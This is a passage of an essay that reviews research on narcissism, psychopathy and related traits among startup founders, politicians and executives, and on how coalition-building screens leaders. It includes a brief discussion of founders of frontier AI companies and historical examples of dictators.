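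The closest evidence comes from crowdfunding, in which many people each contribute a small sum to a project online. One study found that moderately narcissistic people ran more successful campaigns than people at either extreme. Another found that narcissists set lower funding goals, perhaps to avoid a public failure. Lower goals are easier to reach, so a campaign can succeed because its creator asked for less rather than because contributors liked the creator's personality. The second study also included projects unrelated to startups.

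Crowdfunding is a poor guide to venture capital because contributors usually see a short video and a written description, while a venture capitalist may meet a founder many times, call former colleagues and later join the company's board. Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists seem to lose some of their appeal as people get to know them. If the same is true of founders, narcissism should help more in a brief pitch than in a long investigation.

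Narcissistic founders could also attract money indirectly. According to studies in the same review, they more often link their startup's name to well-known businesses to gain trust, and they apply for slightly more patents. Either practice could impress an investor who ignores personality, so investors might fund a disproportionate number of narcissists without preferring them.

### Whether such founders last

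Investors can replace a founder who becomes a liability, unless the founder has kept voting control. Burger and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx in which growing companies often developed better after a change of leader. This does not show that replacement removes narcissists in particular, because a board may replace a modest engineer who dislikes managing people and keep a narcissist who gives excellent presentations.

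Another study in the review found that employees tolerated narcissism more readily in a founder than in a chief executive hired from outside. They may feel that the founder has earned some self-importance by creating the company. People who dislike a founder can also choose not to join, whereas employees of an established company may end up working for a new chief executive they did not choose.

After a failure, founders with low narcissism were more likely to start another company, contrary to the popular image of the narcissist who always bounces back. Burger and colleagues suggest that narcissists blame others and learn less from failure. That explains why a second attempt might go badly, but not fully why fewer narcissists make one, since founders who blame others have little reason to lose confidence. Public failure may also hurt narcissists more, or former partners may refuse to work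 with them again.

Founders may become more narcissistic over their careers. The review cites a 2015 study in which narcissistic tendencies increased the longer people worked as entrepreneurs, although Burger and colleagues say cause and effect are largely unclear. Years of praise, wealth and deferential staff could plausibly have this effect. If so, a psychologist who tested founders after 20 years of success would overestimate how narcissistic they were when they began.

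### The few who built giant companies

There is very little evidence about the most successful founders. Burger and colleagues write that narcissists disproportionately lead surviving "unicorns", which are private startups worth more than a billion dollars or euros. They cite two studies, but neither looked specifically at unicorns. One is Chatterjee and Hambrick's first study of chief executives in the computer industry, and the other is a 2013 study that linked narcissism to wanting to start a business.

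The review calls the successful narcissist a myth, because people remember famous founders and forget the narcissists whose companies failed. To tell whether narcissists succeed more often, researchers would have to compare the founders of giant companies with everyone who tried to build one, not with the general population. Suppose that 30% of the founders of giant companies were highly narcissistic. If 30% of everyone who tried was also highly narcissistic, narcissists would have succeeded as often as other founders. If 50% of everyone who tried was, they would have succeeded less often.

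Even excellent data would leave a lot of uncertainty, because so few people belong to this group. If psychologists tested 20 such founders and found that four were very high in a dark trait, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among similar people would run from about 6% to 44%. The rate could therefore be only moderately above the 2.3% in the general population, or it could be nearly half.

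### From ordinary founders to founders of AI companies

These results apply to founders of frontier AI companies only if the traits that draw people towards business remain common through several further rounds of selection. Founding a frontier AI company takes billions of dollars and the cooperation of researchers who could easily work elsewhere, whereas opening a shop takes little more than savings and a lease. That dependence on other people might exclude founders whom nobody trusts, or it might favour those who are best at winning people over. Studies of students and small-business owners cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

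The founders' motives would also have to be similar to those of the people surveyed. Surveys of business students mostly reach people considering entrepreneurship as a career, while some people may start an AI company because they are interested in the science or fear what others would build. Such motives do not rule out dark traits, since a person can sincerely believe in a mission and still mistreat anyone who gets in the way. But a link between narcissism and wanting to own a business may be weaker among people who care mainly about the technology.

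Most of the evidence on founders' performance comes from young companies and measures success by things like growth or a sale. A founder could do well on all of these measures while deceiving partners or taking risks that fall on the public. To apply to AI companies, the findings would have to hold for much larger organisations and for a different kind of outcome. The more important question for these companies is how founders treat people who cannot stop them, and the studies of new ventures hardly address it.

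Researchers could measure the personalities of a large group of technology founders before any of them raise money, and then follow everyone, including those who fail. Ratings from former colleagues would help correct for founders who describe themselves too favourably. Very few participants would end up running a frontier AI company, but the study could show whether dark traits become more or less common at each stage on the way there.

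## How political leaders compare

None of the studies below gave political leaders and executives the same test of dark traits, which would be the most direct way to compare them. There is therefore no comparable figure for politicians to set beside the 3.9% of American managers who reached the usual threshold for psychopathy. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of politicians' dark traits published since 2002. In 32 of them, other people judged the politicians from a distance. Politicians themselves took part in only seven.

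Researchers have looked for frequent use of first-person pronouns in both executives and political leaders. Studies of chief executives have counted how often they say "I" in interviews. In a 2018 study of political speeches, Yang and colleagues found that four American presidents used more first-person pronouns than five Australian prime ministers did. The counts for executives and politicians can't be compared directly, because speechwriters draft much of what a president says, while an executive in an interview is answering someone else's questions.

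Surveying politicians alongside other leaders is feasible. Florczak, Ludeke and colleagues surveyed Danish municipal politicians and senior bureaucrats about their personalities for *Do birds of a feather flock together?* (2020), and 53% of the politicians and 40% of the bureaucrats answered. A similar survey of politicians and company heads, with questions about dark traits, would be more informative than any comparison available now.

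### What candidates report about themselves

Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, surveyed candidates in six German state elections. They invited everyone who had stood, including candidates of very small parties, and 43.5% took part. To keep politicians from abandoning the survey, the researchers used only six statements about dark traits and avoided offensive ones. The six included "People who mess with me always regret it" and "I want my rivals to fail".

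The candidates averaged 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. Maier and colleagues found that they scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in a 2021 study by Bader and colleagues. The gap looks large, since the standard deviation among the candidates was only 0.70.

The students are a poor comparison group, mainly because they answered different questionnaires, with 16, 35 or 70 questions. All of these are meant to measure D, the common core of dark traits, but an average score also depends on how easy the statements are to agree with. People will agree more readily with six statements chosen to be inoffensive than with harsher ones. Some of the six also mean something different to a politician. A student who wants rivals to fail may be spiteful, but a candidate's rivals are the people on the other side of the ballot, and they have to fail for the candidate to win. Suppose that standing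 for election raises candidates' answers to this one item by 1.5 points. Their average over the six items then rises by

1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25

points, which is half of the smaller estimate of the gap.

Age probably has the opposite effect, because dark traits tend to decline as people get older. The average candidate was 45, so students would normally score higher than candidates. Sex can't explain much either, because male and female candidates differed by less than 0.1 points. The difference between the questionnaires is the bigger problem, and researchers could solve it by giving the six questions to a representative sample of adults.

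Comparisons among the candidates are more reliable, because they all answered the same questions. Younger, more right-wing and more ideologically extreme candidates tended to report darker traits, but candidates' social and political characteristics together accounted for only about 5% of the differences. Candidates who won seats scored 0.13 points lower on dark traits than those who lost, after adjusting for things like age and ideology, although Maier and colleagues had expected darker candidates to win more often. The difference disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for basic traits such as agreeableness, but these overlap so much with dark traits that the adjustment may have removed part of what they wanted to measure. Dark traits did not appear to help candidates win in either analysis. However, sitting members of parliament were less likely to answer, and 38% of the participants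 had stood for small parties without seats, so the survey describes people who run for office better than people who govern.

Danish politicians described themselves much more favorably. In *House of Cards or West Wing?* (2019), Schumacher and Zettler surveyed 239 candidates for the national parliament about honesty-humility, the tendency to avoid manipulating others, breaking rules and seeking status. Low scores on this trait overlap heavily with the core of the dark triad. The candidates reported much higher honesty-humility than a sample of ordinary citizens. More right-wing candidates reported more honesty-humility, the reverse of the German pattern.

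Candidates for parliament have an obvious reason to describe themselves as honest. The Danish candidates also reported being more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience than other people. These are all favourable traits, so the candidates may have been presenting themselves at their best. However, Maier and colleagues cite evidence that politicians don't flatter themselves more than citizens do. They add that some politicians may see tactical skill and a certain ruthlessness as requirements of the job and so admit to them more freely.

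A third study suggests that people low in honesty-humility are more drawn to politics. Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025), in *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, surveyed 11,610 citizens in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. People with lower honesty-humility were more likely to have thought about running for office, to consider themselves qualified, to have been asked to run and to have run. Of the six broad traits in the survey, only honesty-humility was consistently linked to all four outcomes.

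This is the best self-report evidence, because the samples were representative and everyone answered the same questionnaire. People who had once stood for office also answered as private citizens, so they had less reason to protect a public image than a current candidate for parliament. But many of them presumably stood for minor posts, and the traits that lead someone to seek office may differ from those that help them rise. Van de Wardt and colleagues also couldn't tell why people low in honesty-humility were asked to stand more often. Party recruiters may have preferred them, or they may have put themselves forward.

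Neither the German nor the Danish survey covered heads of government. They seldom fill in personality questionnaires, so research on them depends on other people's judgement of their personalities.

### American presidents

Rubenzer and Faschingbauer asked biographers and other experts to describe American presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush on a questionnaire about ordinary personality traits. Psychologists later used the answers to estimate dark traits. Because the experts did not have to decide whether a president was a psychopath or a narcissist, their answers probably depended less on popular ideas of what those words mean.

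Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) estimated two parts of psychopathy for 42 presidents. Smith and colleagues report that fearless dominance, the bold and socially confident part, was associated with higher ratings for overall performance, public persuasion and crisis handling. Impulsive antisociality had almost no benefits and was associated with impeachment attempts and poor character ratings. Fearless dominance is also the part of psychopathy on which Brooks's business sample stood out from offenders and the public. Boldness may be useful in both business and politics, but the business evidence is self-reported and the presidential evidence comes from historians' opinions.

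Watts and colleagues (2013) studied narcissism in US presidents. Presidents with higher estimates of grandiose narcissism tended to get better ratings for greatness, persuasion and crisis management, and they won more of the popular vote. They were also more likely to behave unethically and to face impeachment. Vulnerable narcissism, which involves insecurity and taking offense easily, was linked to unethical conduct and to putting political self-interest first.

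Two studies by Harden link narcissism in US presidents to war. Among 19 presidents who served between 1897 and 2009, those with higher estimated narcissism were more likely to start disputes with other countries without the support of allies, and their wars lasted longer. The three with the highest estimates, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, together started about half of the disputes. Three presidents are a very small sample, and the experts who described the presidents knew about the wars, which may have influenced their descriptions.

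This research compares presidents only with one another, just as most studies of narcissistic chief executives compare only executives, so it does not show whether presidents as a group have darker traits than other people.

### Candidates and autocrats around the world

The largest body of expert ratings comes from a survey run by the political scientist Alessandro Nai. After each election, he and his colleagues ask scholars how well statements such as "wants to be admired by others" fit each leading candidate (Dolan, 2025, *Dark personalities in politicians may intensify partisan hatred*). On average, the scholars have rated top politicians high in narcissism and moderate in psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

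In a 2022 study, Nai averaged the three traits for 49 leading candidates in 22 countries and got 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Maier and colleagues' German candidates averaged 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, where Nai's average would be 3.6. The gap is 1.1 points, about one and a half times the German standard deviation. Maier and colleagues understate it when they describe their average as somewhat lower. Experts rated Nai's candidates, while the German candidates rated themselves. National leaders may really be that much darker than candidates for state parliaments, but it is at least as likely that experts judge politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves.

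Some of the ratings suggest that dark traits can win votes. In one of Nai's studies, candidates whom experts rated one point higher in psychopathy received a 6% larger share of the vote, while Machiavellianism made no difference. The German results do not show this advantage. Nai's experts gave their ratings in the weeks after the election, when they knew who had won. A ruthless campaign that succeeded may look more calculated than one that failed. Voters also know the leading candidates in a national race far better than they know most candidates for a state parliament, so personality could matter more in national races.

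Nai and Toros used the same survey to study leaders with autocratic tendencies, meaning those who try to concentrate power and weaken the courts, press or opposition. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compares 14 of them with 143 other politicians who had stood in national elections since 2016. More than 1,800 scholars provided ratings, with an average of 6.3 for each politician. The autocratic leaders scored higher on all three dark traits, even when compared only with other right-wing politicians, and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. According to the University of Amsterdam's communication research school (ASCoR, 2020), Nai and Toros described the difference in average profiles as consistent and often substantial.

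The comparison is partly circular. Nai and Toros chose the 14 leaders because political and media observers commonly describe them as autocrats, and the experts had seen the behaviour that led to this description. A scholar who knows that a president has threatened judges and insulted opponents is likely to call him callous, but that rating mostly restates his conduct and doesn't independently explain it. The comparison also can't show when any difference arose. A leader might have been callous from the start or become so after years with little opposition.

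Still, these leaders had risen far enough to compete for national office, so if elections and parties keep people with dark traits out of power, they do so imperfectly.

### How far to trust the raters

Voters' personal sympathies strongly affect how they rate politicians. Smith and colleagues describe American surveys in which supporters of opposing parties gave the same president very different scores. De Vries and van Prooijen (2019) asked 203 Dutch voters to rate the leaders of the seven largest parties, and they distinguish two kinds of bias. Voters may judge politicians more favourably if they like them. They may also assume that their preferred politicians share their values, so that an honest voter overrates a favourite leader's honesty.

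Experts are better informed, but they have political views too. The scholars in Nai and Toros's study leaned slightly to the left, with an average of 4.4 on a ten-point scale. More than three-quarters worked in the country whose politicians they were rating, so many had presumably voted for or against them. In a later study of more than 90 candidates, Nai and his colleagues adjusted the ratings for the experts' ideology, and Dolan reports that the main results held. This adjustment can correct for left-wing experts marking down right-wing politicians, but not for opinions that experts of all views have picked up from the same news coverage.

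Agreement between raters is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If six experts have all read the same three biographies, their ratings will agree even if the biographies are wrong. Reputation can also influence scores directly. Haviland and colleagues (2004) compared expert descriptions of 42 well-known leaders with a profile of a typical psychopath. The 13 controversial leaders resembled the profile more than the 29 respected ones did. The controversial leaders may have had worse characters, or their reputations may have led the experts to describe them more harshly.

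A link between dark traits and conduct is more convincing when the evidence for each comes from a different source. Nai's experts rated both the candidates' personalities and the tone of their campaigns, so an expert who disliked a candidate could easily have rated both harshly. But in a study of 50 candidates for the US Senate, Nai and Maier used software to analyse the campaign messages, and candidates with darker ratings still attacked their opponents more. German candidates who described themselves as having darker traits also reported running more negative campaigns. The link with negative campaigning is therefore unlikely to come entirely from the experts' opinions of the candidates.

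None of these methods helps much in comparing politicians with executives. Chief executives' raters are usually directors or employees who have worked with them and may depend on them, while politicians' raters are mostly scholars and voters who have never met them. If politicians got darker ratings, part of the reason could be that strangers are freer to be harsh.

### A common yardstick from Sweden

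Sweden has the closest thing to a single test that both politicians and chief executives took. For decades, almost every Swedish man took two days of military tests at about age 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of who later became a politician or a chief executive.

The tests have several advantages over the studies of dark traits. Everyone took them before starting a career, so later success could not affect the scores. The men had little reason to perform badly, because good results led to better military placements. The psychologists who interviewed them did not know which teenagers would later run a company or a town.

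Dal Bó and colleagues found that average leadership scores rose with political rank. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils scored only slightly above the population average, councillors scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament scored highest. Psychologists gave the scores, from 1 to 9, after interviewing men who had scored 5 or more out of 9 on a written intelligence test. The interviews covered social maturity, persistence, initiative and emotional stability.

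Politicians were very similar to the heads of medium-sized companies. Mayors had the same average scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, 6.4 for leadership and 6.2 for intelligence, although the executives earned about 50% more. Members of parliament scored between these executives and the heads of larger companies.

Even the heads of companies with 250 or more employees were not far ahead. They averaged 6.8 for leadership, compared with 6.6 for members of parliament. The standard deviation in the population is 1.7 points, so the gap is

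(6.8 − 6.6) ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.12

standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve and vary as much as in the population, a randomly chosen head of a large company would outscore a randomly chosen member of parliament about 53% of the time. The gap in intelligence was only slightly larger, at 0.16 standard deviations.

In Sweden, at least, politics and business seem to select people of similar ability from rather different families. Councillors' fathers had almost the same range of incomes as Swedish fathers in general, whereas the fathers of chief executives, especially chief executives of large companies, were much more often well paid. Politicians scored well above their own brothers on ability, so family background can't explain most of their advantage over the public.

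In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same military records to study about 26,000 male chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company, defined as one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), had done better than 83% of men on the intelligence test and 92% in the interview. He was in the top 5% on a measure that combined these two scores with height and gave the most weight to the interview, because it best predicted who became a chief executive. Founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than chief executives of companies outside family control.

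These percentiles aren't comparable to the politicians' scores. Adams and colleagues used interview scores that covered every conscript, while the leadership scores in Dal Bó and colleagues' study covered only men who had done reasonably well on the intelligence test. The same man could therefore rank higher in the first group than in the second.

Adams and colleagues also show that these abilities leave much unexplained about who comes to run a large company. More than 60,000 Swedish men had a better combination of scores than the median head of a large company. Among them, lower-level managers outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. Some of these managers may not have wanted the top job, and others may have lacked luck or connections. Dark traits could also have helped or hurt their chances, but there is no way to tell from the military records.

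The tests measured ability and social functioning. A conscript did well in the interview if he had friends, took responsibility, finished what he started and stayed calm under stress. None of these components directly measures honesty or concern for others. A considerate young man could score highly, but so could a charming and callous one, particularly because outgoing behaviour and calmness under pressure are also part of fearless dominance. An impulsive, hostile conscript would probably have done worse because he would have seemed immature or unstable. The tests might therefore detect some of the impulsive part of psychopathy, but they are a poor guide to the cold, manipulative part.

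The Swedish results are good evidence against the idea that politicians are people who were not capable enough for business, but they cover only men in one country, where parties choose the order of candidates on the ballot and voters rarely change it. Two groups with the same leadership score could also still differ widely in their willingness to harm others.

Only the rows marked "yes" in the table below can be compared with each other, because the men in those rows took the same tests and were scored by the same rules. Scores for the Swedish groups run from 1 to 9.

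| Group | Trait | Measure | Comparison group | Result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American managers | Psychopathy | PCL-R | Pooled adult samples | 3.9% at or above threshold, against 1.2% | No |
| German state candidates | Dark traits | Six-item self-report | Students with other questionnaires | 0.5 to 0.7 points higher out of 5 | No |
| Danish parliamentary candidates | Honesty-humility | Self-report | Ordinary citizens | Much higher | No |
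| Citizens who had run for office, five countries | Honesty-humility | Self-report | Other citizens | Lower | No |
| US presidents | Psychopathy and narcissism | Estimates from expert ratings | Other presidents | Boldness and grandiose narcissism linked to better rated performance | No |
| Leaders with autocratic tendencies | Dark triad | Expert ratings | Other leading politicians | Higher on all three traits | No |
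| Heads of large Swedish companies | Ability, social functioning and height | Military tests, all conscripts | Swedish men | Median in top 5% | No |
| Swedish councillors | Leadership; intelligence | Military tests | Other Swedish groups | 5.8; 5.9 | Yes |
| Swedish mayors | Leadership; intelligence | Military tests | Other Swedish groups | 6.4; 6.2 | Yes |
| Swedish members of parliament | Leadership; intelligence | Military tests | Other Swedish groups | 6.6; 6.4 | Yes |
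| Swedish chief executives, 10–24 employees | Leadership; intelligence | Military tests | Other Swedish groups | 6.1; 5.8 | Yes |
| Swedish chief executives, 25–249 employees | Leadership; intelligence | Military tests | Other Swedish groups | 6.4; 6.2 | Yes |
| Swedish chief executives, 250 or more employees | Leadership; intelligence | Military tests | Other Swedish groups | 6.8; 6.7 | Yes |

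## What building a coalition screens out

Prime ministers and heads of large companies depend on other people to vote for them, promote them or carry out their instructions. Those people can refuse to help someone who lies to them or bullies them, which should make it harder for people with dark traits to gain power. Some extremely cruel people have still found plenty of supporters, so how much harder it is depends on who the potential supporters are and what they want.

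### What makes a filter work

A filter is a stage on the way to power where other people can refuse their support, making some kinds of people less likely to get through. Suppose a member of parliament needs the votes of 100 colleagues to become party leader. The vote can screen out a callous candidate only if the colleagues are free to refuse. If a candidate already controls their careers, or nobody dares to run against her, her win is not evidence of good character.

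The colleagues also need to know what she is like. Those who have worked with her for ten years have seen how she treats her assistants and whether she keeps her promises, while most voters have seen her only on television. Even close colleagues may see only what she wants them to see, so a calculating person could pass this screening where an impulsive one would not.

Knowing a candidate's character makes no difference if her colleagues care more about something else. They may know she is ruthless and vote for her anyway because they expect her to win the next election and save their seats.

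It also matters whether colleagues can remove a leader after choosing her. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes selecting good types of politician from sanctioning poor performance. A vote at the start can only select. A continuing power of removal also gives a callous leader a selfish reason to behave well, and it lets colleagues judge her by what she has done instead of having to predict what she will do. But this works only for as long as they keep the power. Cardinals cannot dismiss a pope after electing him, so they have to rely on their judgement at the start. The heir to a family firm may face no selection at all, but an independent board could still remove him.

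In *The paths of glory* (2011), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues that a long selection process makes the final candidates so similar that it hardly matters which of them wins, while people who bypass the process can be very different. Next Big Idea Club's *Picking Presidents* gives his examples of leaders who were "filtered" by such a process and leaders who were not. Joe Biden, who spent 44 years as a senator or vice-president before his election, is the most filtered American president. A chief executive who inherits the job or comes from outside the company is unfiltered.

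Mukunda tested the theory with historians' rankings and found, as he had predicted, that unfiltered presidents varied much more in performance than filtered ones. He counts both Abraham Lincoln and Woodrow Wilson as unfiltered. A strict filter can therefore keep out exceptionally good leaders as well as terrible ones. The test does not show whether long selection screens out dark traits in particular, because a party may spend decades getting to know its politicians and still not care how they treat other people.

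### Why the number of supporters matters

A leader who needs many supporters has to offer them different things from one who needs few. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) explains this with a mathematical model. The people with a formal say in choosing the leader are the "selectorate", and the smallest number whose support the leader needs is the "winning coalition". The selectorate is the electorate in a democracy, but it may be the party's members in a one-party state, where a handful of powerful people may be enough to keep the leader in office.

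Leaders can give private rewards, such as bribes and monopolies, to their supporters alone, or provide public goods, such as the rule of law, that benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000 to spend, who could use it all on a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. The balance tips at 50 supporters, where

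$1,000 ÷ 50 = $20

and the two options are worth the same.

All the leaders in this model want to stay in office and keep whatever they don't have to spend. The leader with 100 supporters provides the public good because it is the cheapest way to keep her job, not because she is kinder. Her good conduct is therefore weak evidence of good character, and that conduct might not last if she stopped needing so many supporters, for example because AI could do their work.

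The model also explains why supporters may be afraid to remove a leader. A challenger will promise rewards to anyone who deserts the leader, but once he has won he can replace the people who helped him. If he chooses his coalition without favouring them, each one's chance of a lasting place is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 10, that is one in two if the selectorate is 20, but one in 100 if it is 1,000. At one in 100, a supporter who already has a place would be foolish to risk it, so the leader can treat supporters fairly badly without losing them.

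The model treats supporters as interchangeable, which real supporters are not, and the main evidence for it has drawn criticism. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) accepts that some of the team's earlier tests had a statistical flaw, but reports new tests and maintains that coalition size does predict what governments provide. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, and hand out more of the remaining benefits as private rewards. This pattern would be expected if leaders become harder to remove over time, although time in power had a smaller effect than coalition size.

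### Whether nastiness pays at work

The best evidence on whether the need for allies holds back unpleasant people comes from ordinary workplaces. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, measured American students' personalities before their careers began and their power at work about 14 years later. The more disagreeable students did not end up with more power than the others. Disagreeableness includes callousness and manipulation, though it is not a dark trait.

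In the first of two studies, 457 former students of three universities reported how much influence they had over decisions, how much control they had over subordinates, and their rank in the organisation. Extraversion predicted power, with a coefficient of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation, but the coefficient for disagreeableness was 0.045, too small to distinguish from zero. The result was similar for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in aggressive and friendly workplaces. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than those at either extreme.

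The second study followed another 214 former students and also asked 540 of their co-workers, two to four per person, to rate the participants' power and behaviour. The coefficients for predicting power were 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness. The co-workers' ratings of power agreed well with the participants' own, so the result does not come from disagreeable people being unusually modest or boastful about their influence.

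These ratings also help explain why disagreeableness made no difference. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour correlated with power and with the personality participants had reported as students.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating other people | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Caring about and helping other people | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
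| Building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.37 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.28 |

All four kinds of behaviour, including intimidation, went with having more power. Extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people intimidated others more but helped them less. Anderson and colleagues estimated the gain in power from intimidating more at 0.11 and the loss from helping less at 0.16, so the two roughly offset each other. The loss fits with Babiak's research, in which colleagues gave managers with high psychopathy scores low ratings for teamwork.

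In this study, the need for allies cancelled the advantage of nastiness but did not reverse it. As Anderson and colleagues point out, selfish and manipulative people reached powerful positions as often as pleasant ones. If workplaces had screened them out, the coefficient would have been clearly negative.

The result is also less precise than "no advantage" suggests. In the larger study, the 95% confidence interval for disagreeableness ran from −0.04 to 0.14. If these figures were correlations and the relationship held even among the most successful people, very disagreeable people (the top 2.3% of the population) would make up between just under 2% and about 5% of the most successful 1%. The study therefore can't rule out that they are twice as common in that group as in the population as a whole.

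Few participants are likely to have come near that level. They were about 38 on average, and most were presumably in the middle of ordinary careers. The larger study excluded the self-employed and anyone else whose organisation had fewer than five employees. Participants in the second study supplied their co-workers' email addresses, and may have left out people they had fallen out with. Both samples came from selective American universities.

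Anderson and colleagues' data offer little support for their suggestion that power may cause powerful people to behave badly. When they tested participants' personalities again at the end of the study, disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made people nastier, those who had gained it should have scored higher. But a few years in middle management may not be enough to change anyone, and the effect could be stronger in people whom nobody can dismiss. Anderson and colleagues also leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power once they have it.

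### Senators who need co-sponsors

Legislators have to win support again for every bill. A senator who cheats a colleague over one bill may lose that colleague's support for the next, so the Senate is a good place to look for screening that continues after someone takes office. Leanne ten Brinke and three colleagues studied the 151 senators who served between 1989 and 1998 in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2015).

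The researchers collected 502 video clips of speeches on the Senate floor, one for each senator in each two-year Congress. Trained student assistants watched the first minute of each clip and recorded signs of virtue and vice. *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, lists some of these signs. A loud voice without stammers counted towards courage, a sympathetic tone towards humanity, and modest dress or lowered eyes towards temperance. A lack of emotional expression, or a smile at someone else's misfortune, counted towards psychopathy, saying "I" towards narcissism, and an expansive posture towards Machiavellianism.

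The researchers measured a senator's influence by the average number of colleagues who co-sponsored the senator's bills. According to Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power*, that number was closely related to how many of the bills became law. Before senators took on leadership roles, neither virtue nor vice affected their influence. Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate* reports that the most virtuous gained about one extra co-sponsor per bill after they became committee chairs. Senators who showed signs of vice gained no influence, and those who showed signs of psychopathy may have lost some.

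This is weak evidence about character, mainly because the signs are ambiguous. A senator may speak loudly because he is brave, because he has had lessons, or because he is very sure of himself. Someone high in fearless dominance, the bold part of psychopathy, would probably score well for courage. The first minute of a speech is also unusually uninformative, since senators spend it asking to enter their remarks into the record and describing the bill. The researchers chose it to make the clips comparable, but it shows hardly anything about how a senator treats people in private, and a skilled manipulator could easily look modest and sympathetic for 60 seconds.

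If the coding did capture something real, the result is similar to Anderson's in that signs of vice mostly brought neither an advantage nor much punishment. Everyone in the study had already won an election, and the senators with the worst scores could still chair committees. Ten Brinke and her colleagues cautioned that a more Machiavellian approach might work better in other periods or settings.

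More recent evidence from Congress is based on what politicians said instead of how they looked. *Entrepreneurs of conflict* (Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood, 2026) used a language model to find personal insults in 2.2 million public statements by members of the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025). Members who often insulted people got much more media coverage, but they did not raise more money, win by larger margins or pass more laws. They also got fewer seats on prestigious committees and were less likely to co-sponsor bills, according to *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention* (Dolan, 2026). The 25 most combative members had more cable news coverage than the 75 least combative combined.

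The difference makes sense. Party leaders, who assign committee seats, have reason to avoid someone nobody can work with, while television producers, who decide who gets on the news, may want that person. A politician who can reach the public through television may not need many allies in Congress. Insulting people in public is not itself a dark trait, though, and the most insulting members also tended to have more extreme views, which alone could have lost them committee seats. Voters had still elected all of them, some in closely contested districts.

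### Dictators who built coalitions

Stalin, Hitler and Mao all needed supporters to gain power. Hitler's party won more seats than any other in both German elections of 1932, and conservative politicians then helped make him chancellor. Stalin won control of the Soviet Communist Party by allying first with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, and then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev. Mao led a party and an army through years of war before he ruled China.

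Having to build a coalition does not reliably keep cruel people out of power, since Stalin, Mao and Hitler, who are among the clearest examples of cruelty, all got through. Millions of people died under each of them. Althaus and Baumann describe how Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered that their families watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had some of the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film again and again.

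Deception is part of the explanation. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators successfully posed as selfless visionaries working tirelessly for the greater good. But Stalin's colleagues had a warning from Lenin himself, who called Stalin too rude in a note dictated in January 1923 and proposed replacing him as general secretary. The party's leaders learned of the note after Lenin's death in 1924 and still kept Stalin in his post. Zinoviev and Kamenev defended him because they saw Trotsky as the greater danger.

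Zinoviev and Kamenev were wrong about how Stalin would treat them. He had both men shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938. By then he controlled the party and the police, and the people who had once been able to remove him no longer could. He had also spent about two decades in the Bolshevik movement before he led it, so long acquaintance was not enough to screen him out.

Hitler's hatred of Jews was well known by 1932, because he had written about it at length and spoken about it for years. Some of his supporters shared it, and others put up with it because they wanted jobs, national revival or protection from communism. He could win their support without deceiving them about his character, because most of the people he threatened were not people whose support he needed.

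Three infamous dictators can show that a coalition filter sometimes fails, but not how often, because nobody keeps a list of equally cruel people whose colleagues stopped them early. Needing only a small coalition doesn't always produce a cruel ruler. Althaus and Baumann mention Mikhail Gorbachev as someone who rose within an autocratic system and pursued fairly beneficial policies. He rose through the same party as Stalin, though it had changed a great deal by the 1980s.

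Someone can build a large following without having been thoroughly vetted by an established organisation. Mukunda's theory is about that vetting, so his research doesn't contradict the idea that dictators passed a filter. He examined eight highly influential leaders from dictatorships, armies, business and science, and all eight would count as unfiltered in his sense. He chose them because people believe they changed history, so they can't be used to estimate how many unfiltered leaders did nothing remarkable.

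### Loyal to allies, cruel to outsiders

What a leader's supporters want can differ from what everyone else needs. For example, an island of 1,000 people might have two candidates for leader. The fair candidate would treat everyone alike and dismiss an old friend who stole. The loyal candidate has never broken a promise to a supporter, but he plans to take $100 from every islander outside his coalition and divide the money among its members.

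What each supporter would gain depends on how many he needs:

50 supporters: 950 × $100 ÷ 50 = $1,900 each

501 supporters: 499 × $100 ÷ 501 ≈ $100 each

900 supporters: 100 × $100 ÷ 900 ≈ $11 each

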